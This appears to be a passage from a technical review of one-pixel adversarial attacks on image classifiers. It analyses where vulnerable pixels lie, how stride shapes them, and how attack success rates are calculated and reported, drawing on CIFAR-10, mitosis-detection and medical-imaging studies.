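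A pixel's effect can spread widely through the network without changing the classifier's answer. In a successful attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the change began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map. In one failed attack, the change faded almost to nothing. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the true class's score fell from 99% to 52%, but the classifier's answer stayed the same. In a third failed attack, the change also spread widely, but the score only fell from 100% to 99%.

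The pixels in the last two failures may have had about equally strong effects, even though the scores fell by very different amounts. One image could simply have started further from the boundary. The log-odds of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), undo the squeezing of scores near 0 and 1 and equal zero at a score of 0.5. On this scale, the fall from 99% to 52% is a drop of 4.5. If the "100%" was really 99.99%, the fall to 99% was a drop of 4.6.

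Vargas and Su then averaged the maps from 1,000 attacks, of which 318 succeeded and 682 failed. Successful pixels tended to lie nearer the centre of the image, and failed ones were more spread out. The average size of the internal change was very similar in both groups. This makes sense if direction matters as well as size, since a large internal change can barely alter the gap between the classes. The maps show only where a change travels, so we cannot tell from them which class it favours.

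### Moving a successful pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on LeNet, a much smaller and older convolutional network. For each successful attack, they took the original image and made the same change to one of the eight pixels around the attacked one, chosen at random. They also tried the same change on a random pixel anywhere in the image.

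| | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful original attacks | 1,638 (33%) | 2,934 (59%) |
| Same change on a neighbouring pixel still works | 31.3% | 33.1% |
| Same change on a random pixel still works | 3.1% | 4.9% |

On the ResNet, attacking a pixel next to the original target was about ten times as likely to succeed as attacking a random pixel. On LeNet, it was about seven times as likely. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than individual pixels. Neighbouring pixels do share many receptive fields. With a 3-by-3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, six of the nine kernel positions that cover a pixel also cover the pixel beside it, although the kernel applies different weights to the two pixels at each position.

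The further claim that neighbouring pixels are "equally vulnerable" is too strong, because about two thirds of the attacks failed when the changed pixel was moved. The clustering could also arise because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same part of an object, and that part may be important to the classification. Either way, the test gives some support for using differential evolution rather than random search.

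### Trying every position on a tissue tile

In *Chromatic and Spatial Analysis of One-Pixel Attacks Against an Image Classifier*, Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2022) analysed the pixels that earlier searches had found in attacks on the breast-tissue mitosis detector. They also mapped four tiles by brute force, trying 140,608 colours (52 levels each of red, green and blue) at each of a tile's 4,096 positions. This produced about 576 million altered images per original and took five hours. The differential evolution search on the same detector could use at most 20,200 altered images per original.

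The maps show how strongly the detector's score responds at each position. Successful pixels lay in or beside the dark spot at the centre of the tile. The group chose one success and one failure in each direction:

| Original label | Original score | Score under attack | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis | 0.9874 | 0.2689 | 4.4 | −1.0 | yes |
| Mitosis | 0.99998 | 0.99979 | 10.8 | 8.5 | no |
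| Normal | 0.09123 | 0.8635 | −2.3 | 1.8 | yes |
| Normal | 0.000000429 | 0.00000104 | −14.7 | −13.8 | no |

In log-odds, calculated here from the published scores, the two tiles where the attack failed started much further from the decision boundary than the tiles where it succeeded. The failed attacks also shifted the log-odds less, so distance alone doesn't explain the failures. The shift on the second mitosis tile would have been too small to flip even the first mitosis tile.

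Alatalo and colleagues picked these four tiles by hand, so the maps show what can happen but not how often. Mapping all 5,343 mitosis tiles from the earlier experiment, at five hours each, would take about three years.

The central dark spot also makes the maps hard to interpret. It could matter because it is dark, because it is the cell that decides the label, or because it is in the middle. Korpihalkola and colleagues had speculated that the detector learned to associate large dark blobs with mitosis. If so, a bright pixel could lower the score by breaking up a blob, but a single dark pixel would be too small to imitate one. This fits with normal tiles being harder to flip.

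The colours fit this idea less well. Pure yellow was also the most common colour in attacks meant to raise the mitosis score, followed by white and then black. If the detector mainly responded to dark areas, a bright yellow pixel would be unlikely to make a normal tile look like mitosis.

Alatalo and colleagues found that more effective attacks changed the pixel's colour more, but the size of the change cannot be the only factor. A dark purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 80, 50 and 110 changes by a total of 525 levels if it is turned white and 490 if it is turned yellow. Yet in the mitosis-to-normal attacks, the search ended on pure yellow 2,214 times and on pure white only 122 times. Most of the remaining pixels were yellow with a little more blue. The detector seems to respond to the low blue value as well as to the brightness, but nobody has shown why.

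### Why the coordinates were even

In 5,334 of the 5,343 mitosis-to-normal attacks, differential evolution found a pixel whose column and row were both even. Only a quarter of the pixels in a tile meet that condition, so random placement would give about 1,336.

The number of those attacks, 5,343, is also the total number of mitosis tiles that Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked. On 1,594 of those tiles, the search stopped right after its first population. If the count covers the same searches, the pattern appeared even when the search had done little more than pick the best of 200 scattered pixels, so it would be hard to attribute to the way the search moves.

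Alatalo and colleagues attribute the pattern to convolutions with a stride of two, which move the kernel two pixels at a time to shrink the image. With this stride, a 3-by-3 kernel takes three positions across a 7-by-7 image and three down. The grid below shows how many times it reads each pixel.

| Row \ column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
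| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 2 | **4** | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 2 | **4** | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel covers the pixel in row 2, column 2 at four of its positions, but covers the diagonal neighbour in row 3, column 3 at only one. A change to the first pixel therefore feeds into four positions in the next layer. Away from the edges, every pixel with two even coordinates is covered four times.

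Whether the kernel favours even or odd coordinates depends on where it starts. Many networks add a border of blank pixels, known as padding, and a border one pixel wide would make the same kernel favour odd coordinates instead of even ones. A stride of two explains why a network might treat odd and even positions differently, but explaining why even positions had more effect on this detector also requires its exact padding and weights.

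Other work supports the general mechanism. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) noted that strided convolutions can make a network respond much more to some pixels than to others "for no good reason". They suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse, but did not test it. Kim and colleagues measured the imbalance in several ResNets by averaging the output's sensitivity to each pixel over many images. They found a checkerboard of pixels with strong and weak influence on the output, with large differences even between neighbours. The imbalance shrank when they enlarged the kernels to even sizes, such as from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8. They proposed aiming one-pixel attacks at the pixels with strong influence, but did not try this or attack the modified networks.

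Later layers can treat positions even more unequally. ResNets also contain 1-by-1 kernels with a stride of two. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), such a layer uses only a quarter of its inputs, spaced on a fixed grid. A layer that reads every pixel equally often can still treat positions differently because its weights differ. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2-by-2 kernel with a stride of two reads every pixel exactly once, but three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. Brightening a pixel therefore raises the kernel's output at three positions in each block and lowers it at the fourth.

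A small imbalance can produce a count as lopsided as 5,334 out of 5,343. A 7-by-7 kernel with a stride of two, like the one at the start of a ResNet, reads an interior pixel between 9 and 16 times, which is less than a twofold difference. Differential evolution reports only the best pixel it finds. If even positions usually have a slight advantage over similar neighboring pixels, almost every search can return an even position, even when many odd positions would also have worked.

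The stride is a good but unconfirmed explanation for the count. A simple check would be to shift each tile by one column and repeat the attack. If the stride is the cause, the best pixels should still have even coordinates but fall on different bits of tissue. The pattern also affects how far the neighbour test on photographs applies here. All eight neighbours of a pixel with two even coordinates have at least one odd coordinate, so on this detector a pixel two steps away might be a better substitute than an adjacent one.

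### Objects and backgrounds

The dark spot's position and its content are hard to separate on tissue tiles, but photographs allow a more direct comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, outlined the main object in 500 CIFAR-10 images for each of three networks, then restricted differential evolution to either the object or the background.

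| Network | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Network in Network | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

Restricting the search to the object lowered the success rate only slightly, while restricting it to the background cut the rate by more than half. These rates are per image, so they also depend on how many pixels each region contains. Still, the background results show that changing a pixel outside the object can change the label. On VGG-16, the unrestricted search succeeded on 217 images, the object-only search on 208, and the background-only search on 91. Unless the unrestricted search missed some vulnerable images, at least 82 images had a successful pixel in both regions.

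Morshed and colleagues also report that successful pixels often fall in regions of high saliency, the areas that most affect the classifier's output. But researchers often compute saliency from gradients, and Kim and colleagues warn that the checkerboard pattern from strided layers also appears in the resulting maps, so a pixel can have high saliency because of what it depicts or because of its position in that pattern.

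More recent work also suggests that position matters, though it changes more than one pixel. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studied networks trained on images altered by a quick, one-step attack. This training could fail against stronger attacks, mainly, the paper argues, because the quick attack changed the wrong pixels, not because it changed them by the wrong amount. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) mapped vulnerable positions on a far larger scale, using small printed-style patches on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and more than 100 million runs of a ResNet-50. Its smallest patches are 10 pixels wide, and it places them only at every second position, so it cannot show whether odd and even pixels differ.

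Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues found hardly any one-pixel tests on vision transformers, which usually split an image into square patches that do not overlap. With such patches, the first layer uses each pixel only once, so the overlap in the 7-by-7 grid cannot arise. The weights within a patch can still differ from pixel to pixel, so a transformer may also be more sensitive to changes at some positions than at others.

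## How is an attack success rate calculated?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempted attacks, including failed ones. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) divides successful adversarial examples by all adversarial examples, but the denominator has to mean all attempts. If an adversarial example is an altered image that fools the classifier, the formula as written always gives 100%. Researchers differ on which attempts to count and what makes one a success, although surveys often present the formula as settled. Depending on these choices, one experiment on tissue tiles gives a success rate of 91% or 64% for hiding dividing cells from the classifier, and 84% or 0.2% for making it falsely detect them.

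### Which images are eligible?

Classifiers get some images wrong even without an attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked whole test sets from four medical collections and defined the success rate as the percentage of inputs misclassified afterwards, which includes images the classifier already got wrong. This could matter a great deal in their study because the networks were trained on ImageNet photographs and had no further training on medical images, so there is no reason to expect them to classify even an unaltered image of a skin lesion correctly. Their attacks, which could change every pixel slightly, had success rates of at least 99.5% on vision transformers whose weights the attacker knew. Without each network's accuracy before the attack, we can't tell how many of these errors the attacks caused.

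Other researchers count only images that the classifier originally got right, as Vargas and Su did in their neighbouring-pixel tests. Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, used gradient-based attacks on chest X-ray and tissue classifiers, and did not count the classifier's existing errors as successes. It is unclear from their wording whether they also removed those images from the denominator. One of their classifiers, which detects a rotated aorta, is right 78% of the time. If its original errors stay in the denominator, no attack on it can score above 78%.

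A stricter rule is to include only images that the classifier gets right with a high score, which usually makes the attack harder. Kovalev and Voynov sorted their images into ten bands by original score, from 0.5 to 1, and calculated a success rate for each band. The rate dropped sharply above 0.95, most clearly on ovarian tissue. A rate measured only on high-scoring images may therefore understate how often the attack would succeed on borderline ones.

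### What counts as a success?

An attack usually counts as a success if it flips the classifier's label, but some studies also report a stricter standard. When Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked the mitosis detector, they also counted the mitosis tiles whose scores fell below 0.05, meaning the detector gave the wrong answer with very high confidence. Of the 3,407 mitosis tiles that flipped, 895 met this standard.

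When there are several classes, a targeted attack can change the label without producing the target class. Su and colleagues call this "semi-successful" and do not count it as a targeted success, although an attacker who only wants a wrong answer would count it as a success. The definition of success matters even more when one X-ray can have several disease labels. If moving any one of 14 labels across its threshold counts, the attacker has 14 ways to succeed on every image.

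### One attempt or nine?

For their best-known success rates, Su and colleagues counted an image as flipped if any of the nine targeted attacks on it worked. The images came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition website Kaggle. The group later attacked the original CIFAR-10 images and measured success both this way and with a single untargeted attack on each image.

| | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
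|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, each targeted attack | 19.8% | 23.2% | 16.5% |
| Kaggle, any of nine | 68.7% | 71.7% | 63.5% |
| Original, each targeted attack | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Original, any of nine | 22.7% | 32.0% | 30.3% |
| Original, one untargeted attack | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

If the nine attempts on each image were independent, a 19.8% success rate per attempt would flip 86% of the Kaggle images at least once on the first network. The actual figure is 68.7% because the successes are concentrated in fewer images, which could be flipped to an average of about 2.6 wrong classes each.

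The nine attempts do not explain why the rates on the original images are so much lower, because on those images a single untargeted attack did about as well as nine targeted ones. Su and colleagues changed several other things between the two experiments. The Kaggle copy includes rotated, blurred and clipped images and some with random bad pixels. They also retrained the networks with small modifications, relaxed the rule for stopping a targeted search, and used only correctly classified images in the second experiment.

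The change in eligibility can explain only a small part of the drop. If the first network's reported accuracy of 85.6% holds for the Kaggle images, at most 14.4% of them were misclassified before the attack. Even if the attack changed the predicted class of all of those, it must also have changed at least 63% of the correctly classified images to reach the overall rate of 68.7%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images, which would leave fewer images near a decision boundary. This seems the most likely main cause, but the experiments don't isolate it.

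In the Kaggle experiment, Su and colleagues also seem to have treated the network's prediction as the true label, even when it was wrong. A pixel change that corrected a mistake would then have counted as a successful attack.

The network most resistant to one-pixel attacks also differed between the experiments. Of the three tested, it was VGG16 on the Kaggle images and the All Convolutional Network on the original ones.

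Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable if the aim is to count how many images are vulnerable. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends checking each image against all the attacks before calculating the rate. Suppose one attack flips images 1 to 4 out of ten and another flips images 4 to 7. Each has a success rate of 40%, but 70% of the images are vulnerable to at least one. Goodfellow points out that the combined figure is still a lower bound, since an untried attack might flip more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice and adds that comparing attacks makes sense only if the attackers face the same limits.

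Comparing a best-of-nine rate with a one-attempt rate is misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks on language models, likens this sort of mismatch to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

Su and colleagues' comparison with random search has a similar problem. Random one-pixel changes altered the predicted class of 49.7% of the Kaggle images on the first network, 41.7% on the second and 15.6% on VGG16. The paper describes this search as 100 random changes per image, but also reports the same budget of 80,000 evaluations for both methods. Differential evolution's lead would be much more impressive if both methods had 80,000 tries than if random search had only 100.

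### The mitosis detector: 91% or 64%

The result of the best-known one-pixel attack on medical images depends mostly on which searches the researchers left out. Korpihalkola and colleagues kept only tiles that IBM's detector classified confidently, meaning tiles labelled "mitosis" that scored at least 0.9 and tiles labelled "normal" that scored at most 0.1. They ran one search on each of 5,343 mitosis tiles and 80,725 normal tiles, within a limit of five days' computing.

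Korpihalkola and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered tile reached the 0.5 threshold and the search continued past its first population. Many searches failed the second condition because of SciPy's early-stopping rule. Korpihalkola and colleagues describe these searches as failed attacks but leave them out of the denominator of the success rate.

| | Mitosis tiles | Normal tiles |
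|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped after the first population | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Searches kept | 3,749 | 205 |
| Reported flips | 3,407 | 173 |
| Flips as a share of searches kept | 91% | 84% |
| Flips as a share of tiles attacked | 64% | 0.2% |

The early-stopped searches belong in the denominator unless some of them were hidden successes, and the stopping rule practically rules that out. A search stops early only when the standard deviation of its 200 candidates' scores is at most 1% of their mean. If one candidate's score is a distance D from the mean, the standard deviation must be at least D/√199, or about D/14. So when a search stops, no candidate can score more than about 14% below the mean. For a mitosis tile whose candidates average 0.96, the lowest possible score is about 0.82, which is far from a flip. The same reasoning rules out flips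 on the normal tiles.

Consistent with this, the score moved by an average of only 0.06 on mitosis tiles and 0.001 on normal ones in the early-stopped searches. Korpihalkola and colleagues also tried lowering the tolerance, which makes early stopping less likely, but this did not help them find more successful attacks.

The 64% rate is the better measure of how often this attack hides mitosis in a tile that the detector had confidently recognised, which is what most readers will want to know. The 91% rate covers only searches that had already found a pixel with some effect.

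For normal tiles, leaving out the early stops also selected an unusual group. The 205 remaining tiles had an average original score of 0.048. *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, a follow-up by Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen on the same detector, attacked 2,849 randomly selected normal tiles with an average original score of 0.00048, a hundred times lower. Even the lowest-scoring of the 205 tiles, at 0.0036, started higher than at least 95% of the tiles in the follow-up. The 84% therefore describes a small group of tiles whose original scores were already unusually high for normal tiles.

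A single rate that combines the two directions depends on the mix of classes in the sample. The reported flips amount to 4% of all 86,068 tiles, but a sample with equal numbers of mitosis and normal tiles would give about 32% with the same detector and attack. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses balanced samples, with 128 images from each of two classes. Balancing makes experiments easier to compare, but the combined rate no longer reflects the mix of images that a hospital would see.

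### A count that does not fit

The count of 173 flipped normal tiles contradicts other results in the same paper. The 205 tiles had a median score of 0.31 after the attack, but if 173 of them scored above 0.5, the median would also be above 0.5. The mean would be at least 0.44, even if the other 32 tiles all had the lowest reported score of 0.14, but the paper reports a mean of 0.36.

The mistake was already in the first version, *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Automatic Detection of Breast Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020), which contains both the count and the conflicting median and mean. The study appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference in 2021, and the accepted manuscript repeats all three numbers.

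One possible explanation is that someone inverted the count, and that 173 of the 205 tiles actually stayed below 0.5 while only 32 (16%) rose above it. This would fit the other statistics, since a bell curve with the reported mean of 0.36 and standard deviation of 0.15 would have about 18% of its values above 0.5. It would also fit the discussion, where the group describes normal tiles as harder to flip and suggests that a higher success rate would require larger changes. But this is an inference, and the summary statistics could instead come from the wrong set of searches. Only the original results file could show which explanation is right.

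The follow-up results are consistent with an inverted count but cannot confirm it. None of the 2,849 normal tiles reached 0.5 after the attack; the highest score was 0.43. The reported rate of 173 in 80,725 would give about six flips among that many tiles, while a rate of 32 in 80,725 would give about one. But the follow-up also penalised conspicuous colours and used different search settings, which might have reduced the number of flips.

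With either count, the attack flipped at most about 0.2% of the normal tiles, but the correction would lower the success rate among the 205 kept searches from 84% to 16%.

### How much could chance change the rate?

Many medical experiments use far fewer images than this one, so chance affects their measured success rates more. Even if an attack fails on all 100 images in a random sample, that doesn't show that its true success rate is zero. If 3% of all such images were vulnerable, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

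A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true success rate. The method used to calculate it produces ranges that contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The exact interval is 0 to 3.6% for 0 successes in 100, and 11% to 27% for 18 in 100. A second study with 25 successes in 100 would therefore be consistent with a first that had 18, even though its rate is more than a third higher.

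Su and colleagues' 16% success rate on ImageNet comes from about 105 images, so its interval is also wide, at roughly 10% to 24%. The exact number of images is uncertain because they report 105 images and a rate of 16.04%, but 17 successes out of 105 would be 16.19%. Seventeen out of 106 gives the published rate. The Kaggle results are also inconsistent, since every rate from the stated 500 images must be a multiple of 0.2%, and the reported 68.71% is not. The rates on the original CIFAR-10 images match their stated sample sizes. These discrepancies may be harmless, but readers could have resolved them if the paper had given the counts behind each rate.

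When two attacks use the same images, comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores which images each attack flipped. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the images where the attacks disagree. Suppose one attack flips 18 of 100 images and another flips 10, with eight flipped by both. Ten images then flip only under the first attack, and two only under the second. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a difference, even though the intervals, 11–27% and 5–18%, overlap.

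These calculations assume that the images are independent, but tissue tiles often are not, because many come from the same slide and share its staining and scanner settings. The tiles in the mitosis experiment come from a collection of 500 slides, so the 80,725 normal tiles provide less information than tiles from 80,725 separate patients would. Treating the 5,343 mitosis tiles as independent gives an interval of about 62% to 65%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, but changing the denominator shifts the result by 27 percentage points, far more than the width of that interval.

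### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Some studies report accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, which is the share of all images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. It reflects both the attack's effect and the mistakes the classifier made before the attack. For example, suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 100 images, and the images each one already got wrong stay wrong.

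| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Flipped by the attack | 45 | 15 |
| Success rate among correct images | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 45% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all images | 55% | 55% |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy under attack. B looks twice as resistant when judged by success rate, but it misdiagnoses 40 of the 100 images before any attack, so a hospital would need to know both the original accuracy and the success rate. The last row shows the success rate as Curl and colleagues define it. This rate is always 100% minus accuracy under attack, so reporting it alongside that accuracy adds no information.

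Readers who know the original accuracy can often convert between a drop in accuracy and a success rate. Morshed and colleagues cite one-pixel attacks that reduced a medical classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%. If no wrong answers became right, the attacks made 19 of every 88 correct answers wrong, a success rate of about 22%. The drop of 19 percentage points is not a success rate, like the 2–3% reduction in accuracy that Paul and colleagues' one-pixel attack caused on lung nodules, so neither can be compared directly with the 91% for mitosis tiles.

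### What a reported rate should include

Morshed and colleagues list the measures that good evaluations of one-pixel attacks generally report: success rate, queries or running time, visual similarity, and the change in the classifier's confidence. The list is sensible, but it omits the choices about how to calculate the success rate, which make the mitosis result hard to interpret. They also found that only two of the 32 studies they reviewed came with complete code.

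Curl and colleagues also want more measures alongside the success rate. They found almost no correlation between success and how much an attack distorted the image. For vision transformers, the linear correlations with three measures of distortion were between −0.03 and 0.05. This evidence is limited because most of those attacks had success rates close to 100%, which left little variation to correlate with distortion. Still, readers cannot learn from a success rate whether the altered pixel was bright yellow or nearly invisible.

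At a minimum, researchers should report how many images they attacked, how they chose them, and how many came from each class. They should also state the classifier's original accuracy, the pixel budget, the direction of the attack, and the exact rule for success. For the searches, they should give the number per image, the query limit for each, and what happened to any that stopped early. They should report successes as a count as well as a percentage, so that others can check the arithmetic and calculate a confidence interval.

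Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked 5,343 tiles labelled "mitosis" with original scores of at least 0.9. For each tile, they ran one search of up to 20,200 queries, changing one pixel to any colour. The score fell below 0.5 for 3,407 tiles. If the 1,594 searches that stopped early are counted as failures, the success rate is 3,407/5,343, or 64%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 65% if the tiles are independent.

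## Which images and diagnoses are easiest to flip?

The easier direction to flip varies with the kind of medical image. Tsai and colleagues flipped 64% of normal chest X-rays to pneumonia by changing one pixel, but none of their attacks flipped a pneumonia X-ray to normal. The mitosis detector was easier to flip in the other direction. Attacks hid dividing cells in 64% of tiles but caused false detections in at most 0.2%. These differences seem to depend partly on how each classifier behaved before the attack and partly on what the researchers counted as a success.

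### Normal images against diseased ones

Tsai and colleagues attacked five public collections in 2023: skin photographs, OCT scans and three sets of chest X-rays. For each collection they adapted a pretrained ResNet50, changing its first layer to fit colour or grey images and its last layer to fit the number of classes. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and usually ran 100 attacks per class. In the COVID-19 collection they attacked all 400 test images, made up of 200 with COVID-19, 100 with other pneumonia and 100 normal.

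The table gives success rates for the three greyscale collections in which each image has only one label. Recall is the share of a class's unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Collection | Flip | Recall before attack | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | normal to pneumonia | 65% | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| | pneumonia to normal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
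| OCT scans | normal to any disease | 100% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| | abnormal new blood vessels to normal | 97% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | diabetic swelling to normal | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | drusen (deposits under the retina) to normal | 79% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | normal to either disease | 95% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| | pneumonia to normal | 94% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| | COVID-19 to normal | 91% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

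Normal images flipped far more often in all three collections. Extra pixels made little difference by comparison. For COVID-19 images, the share flipped rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, or from three images to five.

Some of the gap may arise because attacks on diseased OCT and COVID-19 images had to change the diagnosis to "normal", while attacks on normal images could change it to any disease. Tsai and colleagues did not report how often an untargeted attack would turn one retinal disease into another. But the pneumonia collection has only two classes, so this difference in targets cannot explain its gap of 64% to 0%.

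### Do flips follow the classifier's existing mistakes?

The pneumonia classifier was biased towards pneumonia even before the attack. Its dataset contains 4,273 pneumonia X-rays and only 1,583 normal ones, and it recognised every pneumonia image but misclassified 35% of the normal ones. With that many false alarms, many of the normal images it classified correctly probably lie close to the decision boundary, where changing one pixel can be enough to flip the diagnosis, while the pneumonia images probably lie further away. This is an inference from the recall figures, because Tsai and colleagues did not publish the original scores or test this explanation.

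The researchers probably didn't count normal X-rays the classifier already got wrong as successful attacks, although that would be a simpler explanation. The skin classifier missed 44% of melanomas without any attack, yet the success rate for melanoma is only 16%, so existing errors cannot have counted as successes there. If the researchers attacked only correctly classified X-rays, then out of 100 normal X-rays, the classifier would get 35 wrong without an attack, one pixel would flip about 42 of the other 65, and only about 23 would stay correct.

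The skin collection allows a better comparison between recall and attack success because it has seven classes. Each attack on it was untargeted and changed one pixel.

| Skin class | Share of images | Recall | Success rate | Most common new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevi (moles) | 67.0% | 95% | 4% | benign keratosis (3 of 4) |
| Vascular lesions | 1.4% | 75% | 10% | mole (9 of 10) |
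| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.1% | 74% | 32% | mole (12 of 32) |
| Actinic keratoses | 3.3% | 62% | 41% | basal cell carcinoma (24 of 41) |
| Benign keratosis | 11.0% | 61% | 41% | mole (18 of 41) |
| Melanoma | 11.1% | 56% | 16% | mole (11 of 16) |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.1% | 35% | 80% | basal cell carcinoma (57 of 80) |

Attacks usually flipped images more often in classes with lower recall. The rank correlation is about −0.77, although with only seven classes, a correlation this strong would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. Melanoma is the clearest exception, with the second-lowest recall, but attacks on it succeeded only 16% of the time. Rarity explains less than recall does. Vascular lesions are almost as rare as dermatofibromas (harmless skin nodules), but the classifier recognised 75% of the vascular lesions and attacks flipped only 10%.

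The 80% for dermatofibroma also comes from very few images. The collection has 115 dermatofibroma images, and Tsai and colleagues set aside a fifth of the collection for testing, so the test set had about 23. At 35% recall, the classifier would have recognised about eight of those. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that some classes had too few images for 100 different attacks, so they probably attacked the same few lesions repeatedly. Those lesions may not be typical of dermatofibromas.

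On skin images, which direction looks easier to flip depends on one class, dermatofibroma. Tsai and colleagues treat moles, benign keratoses and dermatofibromas as "normal" and the other four classes as diseased. They count 83 normal-to-disease flips and 61 disease-to-normal flips, and conclude that normal images are easier to flip. The corresponding rates are 83 out of 300 attacks (28%) and 61 out of 400 (15%). But 60 of the 83 flips came from dermatofibroma. Without that class, the normal-to-disease rate drops to 23 out of 200 (11.5%), slightly below the disease-to-normal rate.

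Their ranking of the classes that images flipped to has a similar weakness. It averages the percentages from each original class, so the four flipped moles count as much as the 80 flipped dermatofibromas. Moles rank first, with 37.5%, but basal cell carcinoma received the most images, 93 of the 224 that flipped, compared with 68 for moles.

### Where recall fails as an explanation

The OCT results contradict the recall explanation. The classifier recognised 100% of normal scans, more than of any diseased class, yet changing one pixel flipped 62% of them. Class imbalance does not explain this either. Normal scans were the largest class, with 51,390 of the 109,309 images, so a bias towards common classes should have protected them. In the COVID-19 collection, normal images again had both the highest recall and the highest attack success rate.

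The COVID-19 recall figures may be unreliable because they don't match the published precision (the share of images given a label that really belong to that class). Every wrong label is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so both measures should imply the same number of errors. On the 400 test images, recall implies about 29 errors and precision about 21.

Even accurate recall figures would not show how close the images are to the decision boundary. A class can have perfect recall even if most of its images are only just on the correct side. This could be true of the normal OCT scans, and the classifier's scores for them before the attack would show whether it is.

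Another possibility is that one pixel can imitate a sign of disease more easily than it can hide one. Fluid in the retina or a cloudy area in a lung can cover thousands of pixels, and changing one leaves the rest in place. In a normal image, a single bright or dark pixel might be enough to suggest disease. This would fit the X-ray and OCT results, but it is speculation. Checking whether small lesions are easier to hide than large ones would help test it.

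### When any change of label counts

The highest success rates came from the multi-label chest collection, which has 112,120 X-rays and 14 disease labels. Most label combinations had fewer than 100 images, so Tsai and colleagues attacked only the five most common groups. Changing one pixel changed the classifier's result for 95% of normal X-rays, 85% of those labelled infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), 94% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 87% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 91% for nodule.

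They counted an attack as a success if it changed the set of labels in any way, even if it left the original disease in place and only added another. Their counts of the resulting labels make it possible to separate the outcomes for the four diseased groups:

| Original label | Became normal | Replaced by other diseases | Original kept, another added | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 54 | 7 | 24 | 15 |
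| Atelectasis | 44 | 27 | 23 | 6 |
| Effusion | 30 | 20 | 37 | 13 |
| Nodule | 28 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| All four | 156 | 81 | 120 | 43 |

A third of the successful attacks on diseased images therefore left the original finding in place. The success rate for these four groups would drop from 89% to 59% if success required the original finding to disappear, and to 39% if it required a "normal" result.

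That is still much higher than the 0% to 5% for hiding disease in the other two X-ray collections, perhaps partly because this classifier has no "normal" score to raise. An X-ray with one disease label is classified as normal once that disease's score falls below 50%, provided the other 13 scores are also below 50%. In the COVID-19 collection, the "normal" score has to exceed both disease scores.

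Training may also have made the normal X-rays unusually vulnerable. Tsai and colleagues left all normal images out of the training set because they expected labels of 14 zeros to mislead the training. Without healthy examples to learn from, the classifier may often have given healthy lungs scores close to a threshold. Of the 95 normal X-rays that flipped, 51 were reclassified as infiltration alone. The researchers suspect that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the most common labels. They give no recall figures for this collection, so readers cannot compare the classifier's errors before and after the attack.

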